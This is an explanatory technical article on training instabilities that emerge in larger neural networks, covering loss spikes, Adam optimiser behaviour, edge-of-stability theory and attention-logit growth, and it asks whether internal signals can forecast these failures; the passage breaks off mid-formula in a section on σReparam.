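# Training instabilities that appear only in larger models, and whether internal signals can predict them

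## What a training instability is, and two ways to predict one

A training instability is a failure in the optimisation of a neural network. The model's error jumps, climbs or stops falling when training should be reducing it. In a model that learns by attempting tasks, the success rate drops or never rises. Many such failures come from a setting that would be wrong for any model, but some appear only in larger models. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues report in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) that teams training large models saw runs break down under settings that had caused no trouble in smaller ones.

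This is a problem because engineers choose many of the settings on small models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open language models. The flagship has 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The team chose how much text to process per update by testing models with the same number of layers as the flagship but only an eighth to a twelfth of its width. Such tests would miss a failure that begins between those widths and the flagship's, and the failure would then appear in the most expensive run.

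### A training run, step by step

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and gives each item in its vocabulary a score, called an output logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns the scores $y_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{y_i}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 items has a loss of about 10.4. The K2-Horizon flagship ended the first phase of its pretraining with a loss near 0.88, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.41 for the right token.

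At each step the optimiser computes the gradient $g$, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. In plain gradient descent the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, with positive curvature $\lambda$. One step turns $x$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda$, every step moves $x$ farther from the minimum, which is why a large learning rate is dangerous. But in a small transformer, Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured curvatures 5 to 14 percent above the corresponding limit of $2/\eta$ and concluded that crossing it does not by itself signal divergence.

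Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each parameter: one of the gradient (the first moment, $v$) and one of its square (the second moment, $u$). The parameter then moves by $\eta$ times

$$\Delta = \frac{v}{\sqrt{u}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, by default $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Numerator and denominator both grow with the gradient, so a parameter moves by something like $\eta$ per step whether its gradients are large or small. This breaks down in two situations. If the gradients shrink to the size of $\epsilon$, the denominator stops shrinking with them and the parameter hardly moves. If they suddenly grow, the second moment lags behind and the step can come out too long, which *K2-Horizon* lists among the suspected causes of sudden jumps in the loss. Warm-up is a precaution for the first few thousand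 steps, during which the learning rate climbs from almost nothing to its peak.

The model is nearly always a transformer, a stack of layers through which each token passes as a vector. Layer $\ell$ adds its output to that vector, $x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$, so the vector, called the residual stream, is a running sum over the layers. This sum can grow, so normalisation layers rescale the vector, commonly by dividing it by its root mean square. A typical entry then has size 1, but a single entry can still approach $\sqrt{d}$ in a vector with $d$ entries, or about 90 at a width of 8,192. The K2 Team suspects that such outliers destabilise very wide models in extreme cases.

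Attention, one component of each layer, moves information between tokens. Token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and every token $j$ that it can attend to has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. If queries and keys have $d_h$ entries each, the attention logit $z_{ij}$ is their dot product scaled down by the square root of that number, $\langle q_i, k_j\rangle/\sqrt{d_h}$. A softmax over $j$ turns the logits into attention weights, and token $i$ receives the weighted average of the values. The weights depend only on differences between logits. With two tokens, a gap of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a gap of 10 gives the token with the lower logit a weight of less than 0.0001. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

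Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage takes most of the compute. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. GRPO, a common reinforcement method, scores each attempt relative to a group of other attempts.

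### Spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss that usually recovers, while divergence is a lasting rise. Counting either requires a working definition. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) call a run diverged once its loss has stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for 600 consecutive steps. The K2 Team flags a spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation.

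Whether a rise in loss counts as recoverable depends partly on how long the team waits. In one excursion of the K2-Horizon flagship, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. The team abandoned that branch 433 steps after the rise began and resumed from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so nobody knows whether it would have recovered, and a 600-step rule could not have classified it. The report on the predecessor model, *K2-V2* (2025), uses "fatal" for spikes on abandoned branches, so the label reflects the engineers' decision as much as the run's behavior. Some failures fit neither category. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes jumps in a chemistry model's loss that were as abrupt as a spike but never came back down.

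The distinction is still worth keeping because the two types of instability can need different remedies and different signals. Both can also occur in the same model. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), changing the learning rate changes the type of instability in runs at a fixed size of 1.4 billion parameters.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can also fail permanently. In a locked run, task success stays at zero however long training continues.

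### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" covers at least three quantities: width (the length of each token's vector), depth (the number of layers), and training length (the number of training tokens). A parameter count combines width and depth, so it doesn't show which one changed. In the K2-Horizon family, the 3.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter models both have 36 layers, but the width increases from 2,560 to 4,096. The next dense model, at 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers and is only a quarter wider than the 7-billion model. A failure that first appears between 3.7 and 7 billion parameters could therefore have a different cause from one that first appears between 7 and 32 billion.

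Adding depth seems riskier than adding width. Wortsman and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to the learning rate grows faster with depth than with width. Zhang and colleagues found more divergences in deeper models, and the chemistry team saw no spikes in models with fewer than ten layers. Nobody designed the three studies to be compared, but they cover different models and different failures, so their agreement is some evidence that depth increases instability.

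A short test on a small model differs from a full run in both model size and training length, and the difference in length is easy to overlook. The K2-Horizon models between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters trained for 1.1 million steps each. Zhang and colleagues stopped their runs at 20,000 steps and counted only the divergences that had occurred by then, so their test could not reveal an instability that begins at step 500,000.

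### Two quantities called entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ options share it equally. For eight equal options, it is 2.08. If one of the eight has 99 percent and the others split the rest equally, it falls to 0.08.

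Research on training stability applies this formula to two largely unrelated distributions. One is the attention weights $A_{ij}$ inside the model, whose entropy is called attention entropy. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) compute $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$ for each token $i$ and average over tokens, heads and examples. A value near zero means that each token attends almost entirely to a single token, and they found such values alongside an oscillating or diverging loss.

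Policy entropy concerns the model's output during reinforcement learning, where "policy" is the name for the model as a chooser of actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes it for the token at position $t$ as

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $o_{<t}$ the answer so far, $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary and $\pi_\theta$ the model's next-token probability. An average over whole answers gives one number for the model. When it is near zero, the model writes almost the same answer every time and has stopped exploring alternatives.

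Attention entropy sums over positions in the text, while policy entropy sums over words that could come next. A head that always puts all its attention on the preceding token has an attention entropy of zero, even if the model is very uncertain about the next word. A low value is also not equally worrying for both. Successful training should lower policy entropy somewhat, since a model that has learned the right answer is more confident in it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) treats a rapid drop as harmful. The two are easy to confuse because both literatures use the phrase "entropy collapse".

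### Forecasts, warnings and late alarms

One way to predict an instability is to extrapolate from smaller models. Before training a larger model, an engineer measures some internal quantity in several small ones, fits its trend against size, and uses the trend to predict whether the larger model will cross a threshold for instability. Wortsman and colleagues did this for a model of 4.8 billion parameters. The loss is a poor choice of quantity because it can look normal in every small model. The quantity has to change gradually while the loss is still normal.

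Prediction can also mean detecting a signal during a run that precedes that run's failure. This requires only the run's log, not small models. It saves less, because the compute used before the warning is already gone and the architecture is hard to change mid-run. But it can catch failures whose causes were absent from the small runs, such as a bad stretch of data. Success at one kind of prediction is little evidence of success at the other, because a quantity may vary predictably with model size without indicating the step at which a run will fail.

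Detection differs from both kinds of prediction, but people easily mistake it for early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for failures in generated text, where a model falls into a loop of repeated phrases. A rule that checked only whether the answer had hit its length limit separated failed from healthy answers almost perfectly, but it could never fire before the loop began. The same confusion can arise in training. The automatic monitor on the K2-Horizon flagship rewound the run when ten consecutive steps all had a loss above 0.97 and the largest exceeded 1.2. This is a sensible safeguard, but it acts only after the loss has spiked.

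A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. The K2-Horizon monitor checks the log every 30 minutes, so a warning ten steps before a failure would usually come too late. The signal must also catch most failures without stopping many healthy runs, which is difficult because making a monitor more sensitive also raises more false alarms. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed each monitor one false alarm per five healthy runs. Excluding a rule that used the same criterion as many of their failure labels, the best monitor caught 41 of 100 failures and stopped 41 of 200 healthy runs. Half of its alarms were false in this sample, where a third of the runs failed. If only one run in twenty failed, the same rates would make about nine in ten alarms false.

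The last requirement is a threshold that carries over to new settings. It is easy to find a threshold after seeing which runs failed, so Zhao and colleagues tested each one on runs from sources they hadn't used to fit it. The K2 Team's limits are absolute loss values, and the team notes that they need retuning whenever the loss range shifts. Even when a quantity is clearly linked to failure, its threshold can depend on the cause. For attention logits, Zhang and colleagues put it near 4,000 when the cause is a high learning rate and near 1,800 when it is noisy data. In reinforcement fine-tuning, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a rule based partly on policy entropy, with thresholds set from four collapses, that predicted three further collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead. Testing on new collapses is the right approach, but these are very few cases.

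### Invisible at the settings tried

Calling a failure invisible at small scale means that it did not appear at the settings somebody tried. Suppose each model has a highest learning rate at which it still trains, and this limit falls as the model grows. A fixed learning rate can then be below the limit for every small model and above it for the large one. The failure seems to appear with size, but a higher learning rate would have produced it in the small models too. Wortsman and colleagues confirmed this for two failures first seen in large runs.

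"The same recipe" can mean the same hyperparameter values or the same rule for choosing them. The K2-Horizon team lowered the peak learning rate as model size increased, from $8\times10^{-4}$ for the smallest model to $1.4\times10^{-4}$ for the flagship, so a comparison across that family keeps the rule constant while the learning rate changes.

An unstable setup can also train smoothly by chance. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on noisy data four times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and two of the runs diverged. They also ran a clean-data baseline with 20 seeds at every size and saw no divergence. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent after 20 smooth runs, and as high as 95 percent after only one.

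## Early large runs that broke down where smaller ones had not

The first public evidence of instability tied to model size came from a few language models that companies and universities trained in 2022 and 2023. Each run cost too much to repeat with a second seed, so the evidence is mainly engineers' accounts of single runs. During these runs, the engineers often changed several things at once to keep training going.

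### Spikes that did not come back with the data

The best-known case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained in 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, reports that PaLM's loss spiked roughly 20 times, while *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens of spikes. After a spike, the PaLM team returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data the model had seen just before and during the spike. The spike then did not recur.

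The team later fed the skipped batches to the model when it was in a different state, and the loss did not spike. The text in those batches therefore could not have caused the spikes alone, but it may have contributed, since skipping it had helped. Molybog and colleagues infer that a spike needs both a particular batch and a particular state of the training run.

Later experiments on small models support this reading but suggest that the remedy is less effective. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spikes. Masking as few as 0.2 percent of the tokens, those with the highest loss, hid the spikes but made the model learn less well. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) reports that spikes depend on both the order of the data and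 the model's starting parameters, while ordinary fluctuations in the loss follow the order of the data regardless of the starting parameters.

### Two runs in 16-bit arithmetic

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures in a cluster of 992 processors led to at least 35 manual restarts during two months of training Meta's OPT-175B. The run is often cited for its restarts, but the paper describes loss divergences separately and doesn't count them. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, and the run recovered.

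During divergences, the size of the final layer's activations spiked and the loss scalar crashed to zero. The loss scalar is a factor used when training in 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format). The software multiplies the loss by this factor so that small gradients do not round to zero, and lowers it whenever gradients become too large for the format. The team used both measurements to choose restart points, taking checkpoints where the scalar was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. However, the team reports only that the measurements correlated with the divergences, not whether either one changed before the loss diverged.

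It is hard to say which remedy worked, because the team also tightened gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's overall length) from 1.0 to 0.3, reset the loss scalar and moved to a newer version of the training software. The role of size is just as hard to isolate, because the unstable run was the largest OPT model but also had a higher peak learning rate than the next size down. The 175-billion-parameter model peaked at $1.2\times10^{-4}$, 50 percent above the $0.8\times10^{-4}$ used at 66 billion. Across the smaller models, the peak learning rate had never risen from one size to the next.

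The OPT team did use small models to anticipate one problem. It dropped parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, after finding that they tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm (the overall length of the gradient) at 1.3 billion parameters.

In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI report more than 30 failed trial runs at around 100 billion parameters. They describe the difficulties as unexpected compared with training models of about 10 billion. They also found that a collapse usually came a few steps after a spike in the gradient norm, which made the spike a warning sign. The spikes mostly came from the embedding layer, the first layer, which turns each token into a vector. Early in training, its gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers.

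They multiplied the embedding layer's gradient by 0.1, which removed most of the spikes. The loss still diverged three times in the final run, all late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped then too. It isn't clear why this works, because Adam's step barely depends on the overall scale of the gradients, so a constant factor of 0.1 nearly cancels. The benefit may have come through gradient clipping, which scales down every layer's gradient when their combined norm is too large. A smaller embedding gradient would then mean less scaling down for the other layers. Shrinking the gradient may also have eased problems caused by FP16's limited range.

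Zeng and colleagues attribute the frequent spikes to 16-bit arithmetic. As the model grew, its attention logits exceeded the largest number FP16 can hold, a scale-related problem that a wider number format would have hidden. OPT-175B also used FP16. However, PaLM used BF16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range, and still spiked, so the number format cannot be the whole explanation. The gradient norm does not always give much warning of a spike either, as the 2026 training of *K2-Horizon* showed.

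### Adam updates with two peaks

Molybog and colleagues, also at Meta, set out to reproduce PaLM's spikes with different hardware, code and data. They trained four models.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Samples per batch | Learning rate | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2,048 | about $10^{-4}$ | none |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | 8,192 | about $10^{-4}$ | none |
| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 8,192 | about $6\times10^{-5}$ | moderate |
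| 546 billion | 108 | 20,480 | 65,536 | about $2\times10^{-5}$ | prominent |

The largest model used a batch 32 times the size of the smallest model's and a fifth of its learning rate, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of size. The two middle models, with 30 and 65 billion parameters, are a better comparison because they had the same width and batch size. Only the larger one became unstable, even though its lower learning rate should have made it more stable. It also had more than twice as many layers. This is a single pair of runs, but it fits the other evidence that increasing depth is riskier than increasing width.

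The theory starts from the ratio $r = v/\sqrt{u}$ of Adam's two running averages, which is the update $\Delta$ without $\epsilon$ in the denominator. In healthy training, a parameter's gradients at successive steps are nearly independent, so positive and negative gradients partly cancel in $v$, and the ratios across a layer form a bell curve around zero. If a parameter instead receives the same gradient $g$ at every step, $v$ approaches $g$ and $\sqrt{u}$ approaches $|g|$, so the ratio is close to $+1$ or $-1$ however small the gradient is. (The paper's version of the formula gives $\pm0.92$.) Across a layer full of such parameters, the ratios form two separate peaks.

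A spike begins when some early layers have already learned useful features and their gradients shrink below $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Their updates almost vanish: a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ gives $\Delta \approx 0.01$. Because these layers hardly move and a very large batch averages out most of the noise, their gradients are similar from one step to the next. The distribution of the ratio $r$ develops two peaks, but the actual update stays near zero, so the loss shows no sign of this.

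But the later layers keep changing, and eventually a batch arrives for which the old features no longer suit the rest of the model. The early layers' gradients jump above $\epsilon$. A steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ would give $\Delta \approx 0.91$, about 90 times the earlier update. Layers that had barely been changing now move nearly all their parameters by almost the full learning rate at once. This raises the loss, which enlarges the gradients and pushes the updates closer to the two-peaked distribution. This feedback stops when the gradients vary so widely that they are no longer correlated. The updates then return to a bell-curve distribution, and the loss usually returns to its earlier level.

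This would explain PaLM's replay test. Skipping the batch removes the trigger, and the same batch does no harm later if the optimiser has left the dangerous state.

Several measurements fit this account. Around two spikes in the 546-billion-parameter model, gradients were orders of magnitude smaller in the early layers than in later ones, and in four layers they were below $10^{-8}$. The early-layer gradients began to explode one step before the loss did. Most layers kept bell-shaped distributions, but in the larger models the number of layers with two-peaked distributions grew during training. Molybog and colleagues found no such layers in the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models.

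They also examined three snapshots from the end of the 546-billion-parameter run, when spikes dominated the loss curve. At step 150,000 the loss had just returned to about its level before a spike. At step 150,250 a new spike had begun, and by step 150,500 the loss had stopped rising but remained high. In the token-embedding layer, the distribution of actual updates was far from that of the ratio $r$ at step 150,000 but closely matched it at step 150,250, as the theory predicts for a spike in progress. The distributions did not show which spikes would recover, and the theory does not predict this either.

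The two peaks are a doubtful warning signal because they could form and dissolve without any prominent spike. At best, they mark a model as susceptible to spikes. In early experiments, resetting the optimiser or reducing $\epsilon$ when the distribution changed shape kept the peaks from forming, but this is not yet evidence that either step prevents spikes in a large run.

The mathematical argument that two-peaked updates cause divergence is weaker than the measurements. It implies that the largest safe learning rate falls as $1/n$ in a model with $n$ parameters, so the limit would be 78 times lower at 546 billion parameters than at 7 billion. This result depends on modelling the curvature of the loss as a random matrix whose typical eigenvalue grows in proportion to $n$, and the paper notes that earlier studies of curvature had not considered how it changes with model size. The paper also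 claims that a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs, which is wrong for normally distributed entries because the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is then about 0.8.

### An outdated second moment

A second paper from April 2023, *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, found a simpler fault in Adam. The models in the paper learn to match images with captions. The part that processes images cuts each one into patches, which its first layer, the patch embedding, turns into vectors.

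Adam updates the second moment by $u \leftarrow \beta_2 u + (1-\beta_2)g^2$, where $\beta_2$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been about 1 and suddenly jumps to 100. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $u$ rises only to about 11, and the new gradient is 30 times as large as $\sqrt{u}$. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $u$ rises to about 501 and the factor is 4.5. A slow average thus leaves Adam scaling its step for gradients that no longer exist. The paper tracks this with

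$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\left(g_t^2/u_t\right)},$$

taken over one layer's parameters. A value near 1 means that the second moment is up to date.

In the patch embedding, this quantity spiked 1 to 8 steps before 28 of 30 loss spikes, though the counts in the appendix (14 of 15 for the larger model and 13 of 15 for the smaller) add up to 27. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only about 1 percent of loss spikes would match this way by chance. But the larger model had 76 spikes in the quantity and only 15 in the loss, so about four in five alarms would have been false. The researchers also chose thresholds that picked out what looked like spikes in these same runs. The the signal also depended on the layer measured, and in a layer from the middle of the same model it preceded none of the loss spikes.

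Eight steps is too little time for an engineer to respond, but the optimiser can react immediately. The paper's modified Adam divides each layer's learning rate by $\mathrm{RMS}_t$ whenever $\mathrm{RMS}_t$ exceeds 1. This removed the spikes and gave better accuracy than ordinary gradient clipping. False alarms matter less here because each one only shortens a single step instead of interrupting the run.

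The evidence on size is clearer here than for the language models. With learning rate and batch size fixed, larger models had more spikes. Raising the batch size or the learning rate also produced more spikes. Lowering $\beta_2$ eliminated them, but setting it too low slowed learning. The runs lasted only 20,000 steps, and the results cover only fast spikes. A 22-billion-parameter vision model from the same period failed in a different way, as its attention logits slowly grew.

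An outdated second moment alone probably doesn't explain the language-model spikes. OPT-175B, GLM-130B and Meta's four models all used $\beta_2 = 0.95$, at which a gradient loses most of its weight in the average within a few dozen steps, yet the larger ones were still unstable. For an outdated second moment to cause their spikes, their gradients would have had to jump much more sharply than those of the image models.

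GLM-130B's abnormal gradients, Meta's two-peaked updates and the outdated second moment all appeared at the input end of the network. But GLM-130B's embedding gradients were unusually large early in training, while the early layers' gradients in Meta's 546-billion-parameter model were unusually small until a spike began.

### Training at the edge of stability

A more general account starts with the curvature of the loss, for which plain gradient descent has a stability limit of $2/\eta$. Training tends to raise the curvature to that limit, where it then hovers. This regime is called the edge of stability.

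Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, showed that Adam has its own version. Because Adam scales each parameter's step separately, the relevant quantity is the preconditioned curvature, meaning the curvature after that rescaling. If the second moment stood still, the limit would be

$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

where $\beta_1$ sets how slowly the average of the gradient fades. At the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ this is $38/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues trained small image networks on the whole dataset at every step, and the preconditioned curvature rose to this value and stayed there, over a range of learning rates.

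At small learning rates, Cohen and colleagues could follow the cycle that keeps the preconditioned curvature near the stability limit. The curvature rises until it crosses the limit, and the parameters then oscillate ever more widely along one direction, which produces large gradients. These gradients increase Adam's second-moment estimate, so Adam takes smaller steps and the preconditioned curvature drops back below the limit. At larger learning rates, the model could instead jump to a flatter region. Cohen and colleagues attribute both small bumps and large spikes in the loss to this instability.

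The match is looser in ordinary training, where each step uses a small batch. The curvature of an image network trained this way stayed below the limit, and was further below it with smaller batches. In a translation transformer with a less stable placement of its normalisation layers, both the curvature and the loss spiked near the end of warm-up, and training failed.

Edge-of-stability theory is still a conjecture for the early language models because their teams reported gradients, activations and updates rather than curvature. A lower learning rate also raises the limit on preconditioned curvature, $38/\eta$, which is 380,000 for Meta's 7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 million for the 546-billion-parameter one. The theory can therefore explain the larger model's spikes only if its preconditioned curvature was at least five times the smaller model's, and it doesn't explain why curvature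 should grow that fast with size.

### Where the explanations conflict

The outdated second moment and the edge of stability are compatible explanations for loss spikes. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* recommends Cohen and colleagues' work as the more general treatment, and *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines the two explanations. Normally, rising gradients quickly enlarge the second moment and end the instability, so the loss only oscillates. But if the second moment keeps shrinking while the gradients rise, the preconditioned curvature stays above the stability limit for many steps and the loss spikes.

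The simplest example is a single parameter with loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose curvature is always 1. Gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spikes even at far lower rates. As $\theta$ approaches zero, its gradients shrink, and so does $u$, Adam's running average of squared gradients. The effective learning rate $\eta/\sqrt{u}$ therefore climbs until it reaches about 38. This shows that Adam can spike without any change in curvature, which counts against the explanation that spikes occur because regions of lower loss are more sharply curved. Curvature may still have played a part in the large runs.

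Bai and colleagues also propose using the preconditioned curvature along the gradient as a warning sign, instead of the largest curvature in any direction. In their tests, it predicted spikes more accurately. Farid provides some independent evidence that direction matters. In the small transformer whose largest curvatures were above $2/\eta$ without divergence, the curvature along the actual step equaled $2/\eta$.

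Meta's two-peaked updates are harder to reconcile with an outdated second moment. Both explanations begin with small gradients that suddenly grow, but they have opposite implications for $\epsilon$. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it so that layers with small gradients keep learning and their gradients do not become correlated. But if the problem is a second moment that is too small, $\epsilon$ helps by keeping the denominator from getting too small, and lowering it makes the first step after a jump in the gradients even larger. A large run in which only $\epsilon$ changed could distinguish the two explanations. The remedies that teams used don't help to distinguish them, since all the explanations predict that a lower learning rate helps.

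Molybog and colleagues blame Adam partly because it was the one element common to every large training experiment, and they ask for a comparison with another optimiser. The OPT team briefly switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, but progress soon stalled and they switched back, so the attempt did not show whether Adam was to blame.

Recent work still treats the cause as unsettled. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* calls spikes in language-model pretraining mysterious in both theory and practice. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds little research on how Adam's rescaling moves the curvature relative to the stability limit. The tests also remain small. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), for example, uses three small image networks.

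One newer result is hard to explain by the optimiser alone. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* compared five pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair had the same seed and differed only in whether the normalisation layers had learnable scaling factors. Adding the factors greatly reduced the fast spikes, although Adam and its settings stayed the same. This experiment was better controlled than any of the early large runs, but it used small models at deliberately high learning rates. Molybog and colleagues had warned that a spike reproduced at small scale may not have the same cause or remedy as one in a large run.

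## Why attention scores grow until attention collapses onto single tokens

Most early language-model failures were sudden spikes, but growing attention logits cause a slower failure. Over hundreds or thousands of steps, the logits rise until each token attends almost entirely to a single token, and the loss climbs without recovering.

### A failure at 8 billion parameters

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer (a transformer whose tokens are image patches). At the start of 2023, the largest vision transformer that used all its parameters on every image had 4 billion. As Google scaled up, training broke down in models of around 8 billion parameters. The loss fell normally at first but was rising steadily within 2,000 steps. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the attention logits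 quickly passed 50,000 in magnitude. The attention weights became almost one-hot (one weight near 1, the rest near 0), and the loss and gradients then became unstable.

The remedy was QK-norm, which the team took from unpublished work by Justin Gilmer and others. It normalises each query and key before multiplying them:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\langle \mathrm{LN}(q_i), \mathrm{LN}(k_j)\rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

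where LN is a normalisation layer. With this change the 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged, and ViT-22B trained for 177,000 steps at a peak learning rate of $10^{-3}$.

Eight billion parameters is probably not a fixed threshold for this instability. Earlier teams had avoided instability by lowering the learning rate as their vision transformers grew, from $10^{-3}$ to $4\times10^{-4}$. Djolonga and colleagues retrained some of the smaller sizes with QK-norm at the full $10^{-3}$. The advantage over the old recipe increased with model size. They attributed this to the higher learning rate, although the new models also used lower numerical precision. Lowering the learning rate may therefore have hidden the same problem in smaller models for years.

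### From longer queries and keys to one-hot attention

An attention logit depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle $\varphi$ between them:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert \cos\varphi}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

An attention logit, the dot product of a query and a key, can grow because the vectors get longer or because they align more closely. Wortsman and colleagues found that the growth came from longer vectors. The logits therefore grow quadratically with vector length, quadrupling when queries and keys both double in length.

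The softmax turns growth in the logits into a much more abrupt change in the attention weights. Suppose a token can attend to 512 tokens, and one has a logit that exceeds all the others by a fixed amount.

| Lead of the top logit | Attention weight on that token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 6.24 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.00002 |

At a lead of 5, the entropy is 5.37, so attention is spread widely. Doubling the lengths of the queries and keys raises the lead to 20, and the entropy falls nearly to zero.

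Very large logits also make attention sensitive to small changes. If a token's logit is 50,000, lengthening its key by 0.1 percent adds 50 to it without changing the other tokens' logits. When the two highest logits are close, a single tiny weight update can move nearly all the attention from one token to the other.

It is less clear why larger models should be more prone to this. Zhai and colleagues offer an explanation based on width. Adam's small changes to the individual entries of a wide weight matrix can add up to an update with a large spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For an idealised Adam update of a $w \times w$ matrix, they prove that the update's spectral norm is at least $\sqrt{w}$ times a factor that depends on how noisy the gradients are. If noise accounts for half of each entry's mean squared gradient, that factor is 0.71. This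 minimum is 1.9 times as large at ViT-22B's width of 6,144 as at 1,664, the width of an earlier vision transformer with 1.8 billion parameters, and a logit depends on the product of two such weight matrices.

This can only be part of the explanation. Without QK-norm, Wortsman and colleagues saw the failure more often in larger models whether they had added width or depth, and the argument doesn't cover depth. They also tried μParam, which lowers each matrix's learning rate in proportion to its width. That should more than offset the $\sqrt{w}$, but the models still needed QK-norm at high learning rates. Dividing the logits by $d_h$ instead of $\sqrt{d_h}$ didn't make QK-norm unnecessary either.

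### How low attention entropy can go

Zhai and colleagues also prove how far the entropy can fall for weights of a given size. Let $X$ be the matrix whose $T$ rows are the token vectors entering an attention layer, and let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the weight matrices that turn them into queries and keys. Write $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ for the spectral norm and define

$$s = \lVert W_K W_Q^{\top}\rVert_2\,\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_2, \qquad \beta = \exp\!\left(-s\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{T-1}}\right).$$

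The number $s$ limits how large the logits can be, with one factor for the weights and one for the input. (The theorem leaves out the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.) If $A_i$ is the row of attention weights for token $i$, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) \;\ge\; \log\bigl(1+(T-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{s\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}.$$

For large $s$ and $T$, the right-hand side shrinks roughly like $T s e^{-s}$, so a modest increase in the weights allows the entropy to fall dramatically. The entropy is lowest when one logit is higher than the rest and the rest are equal, as in the example with 512 tokens. The entropies in that table are therefore the lowest possible for $s$ of about 0, 10 and 20.

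By the theorem, a large $s$ is necessary for collapse. It isn't sufficient, because a token with many equally large logits still spreads its attention evenly.

Their remedy, σReparam, acts on the weights. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

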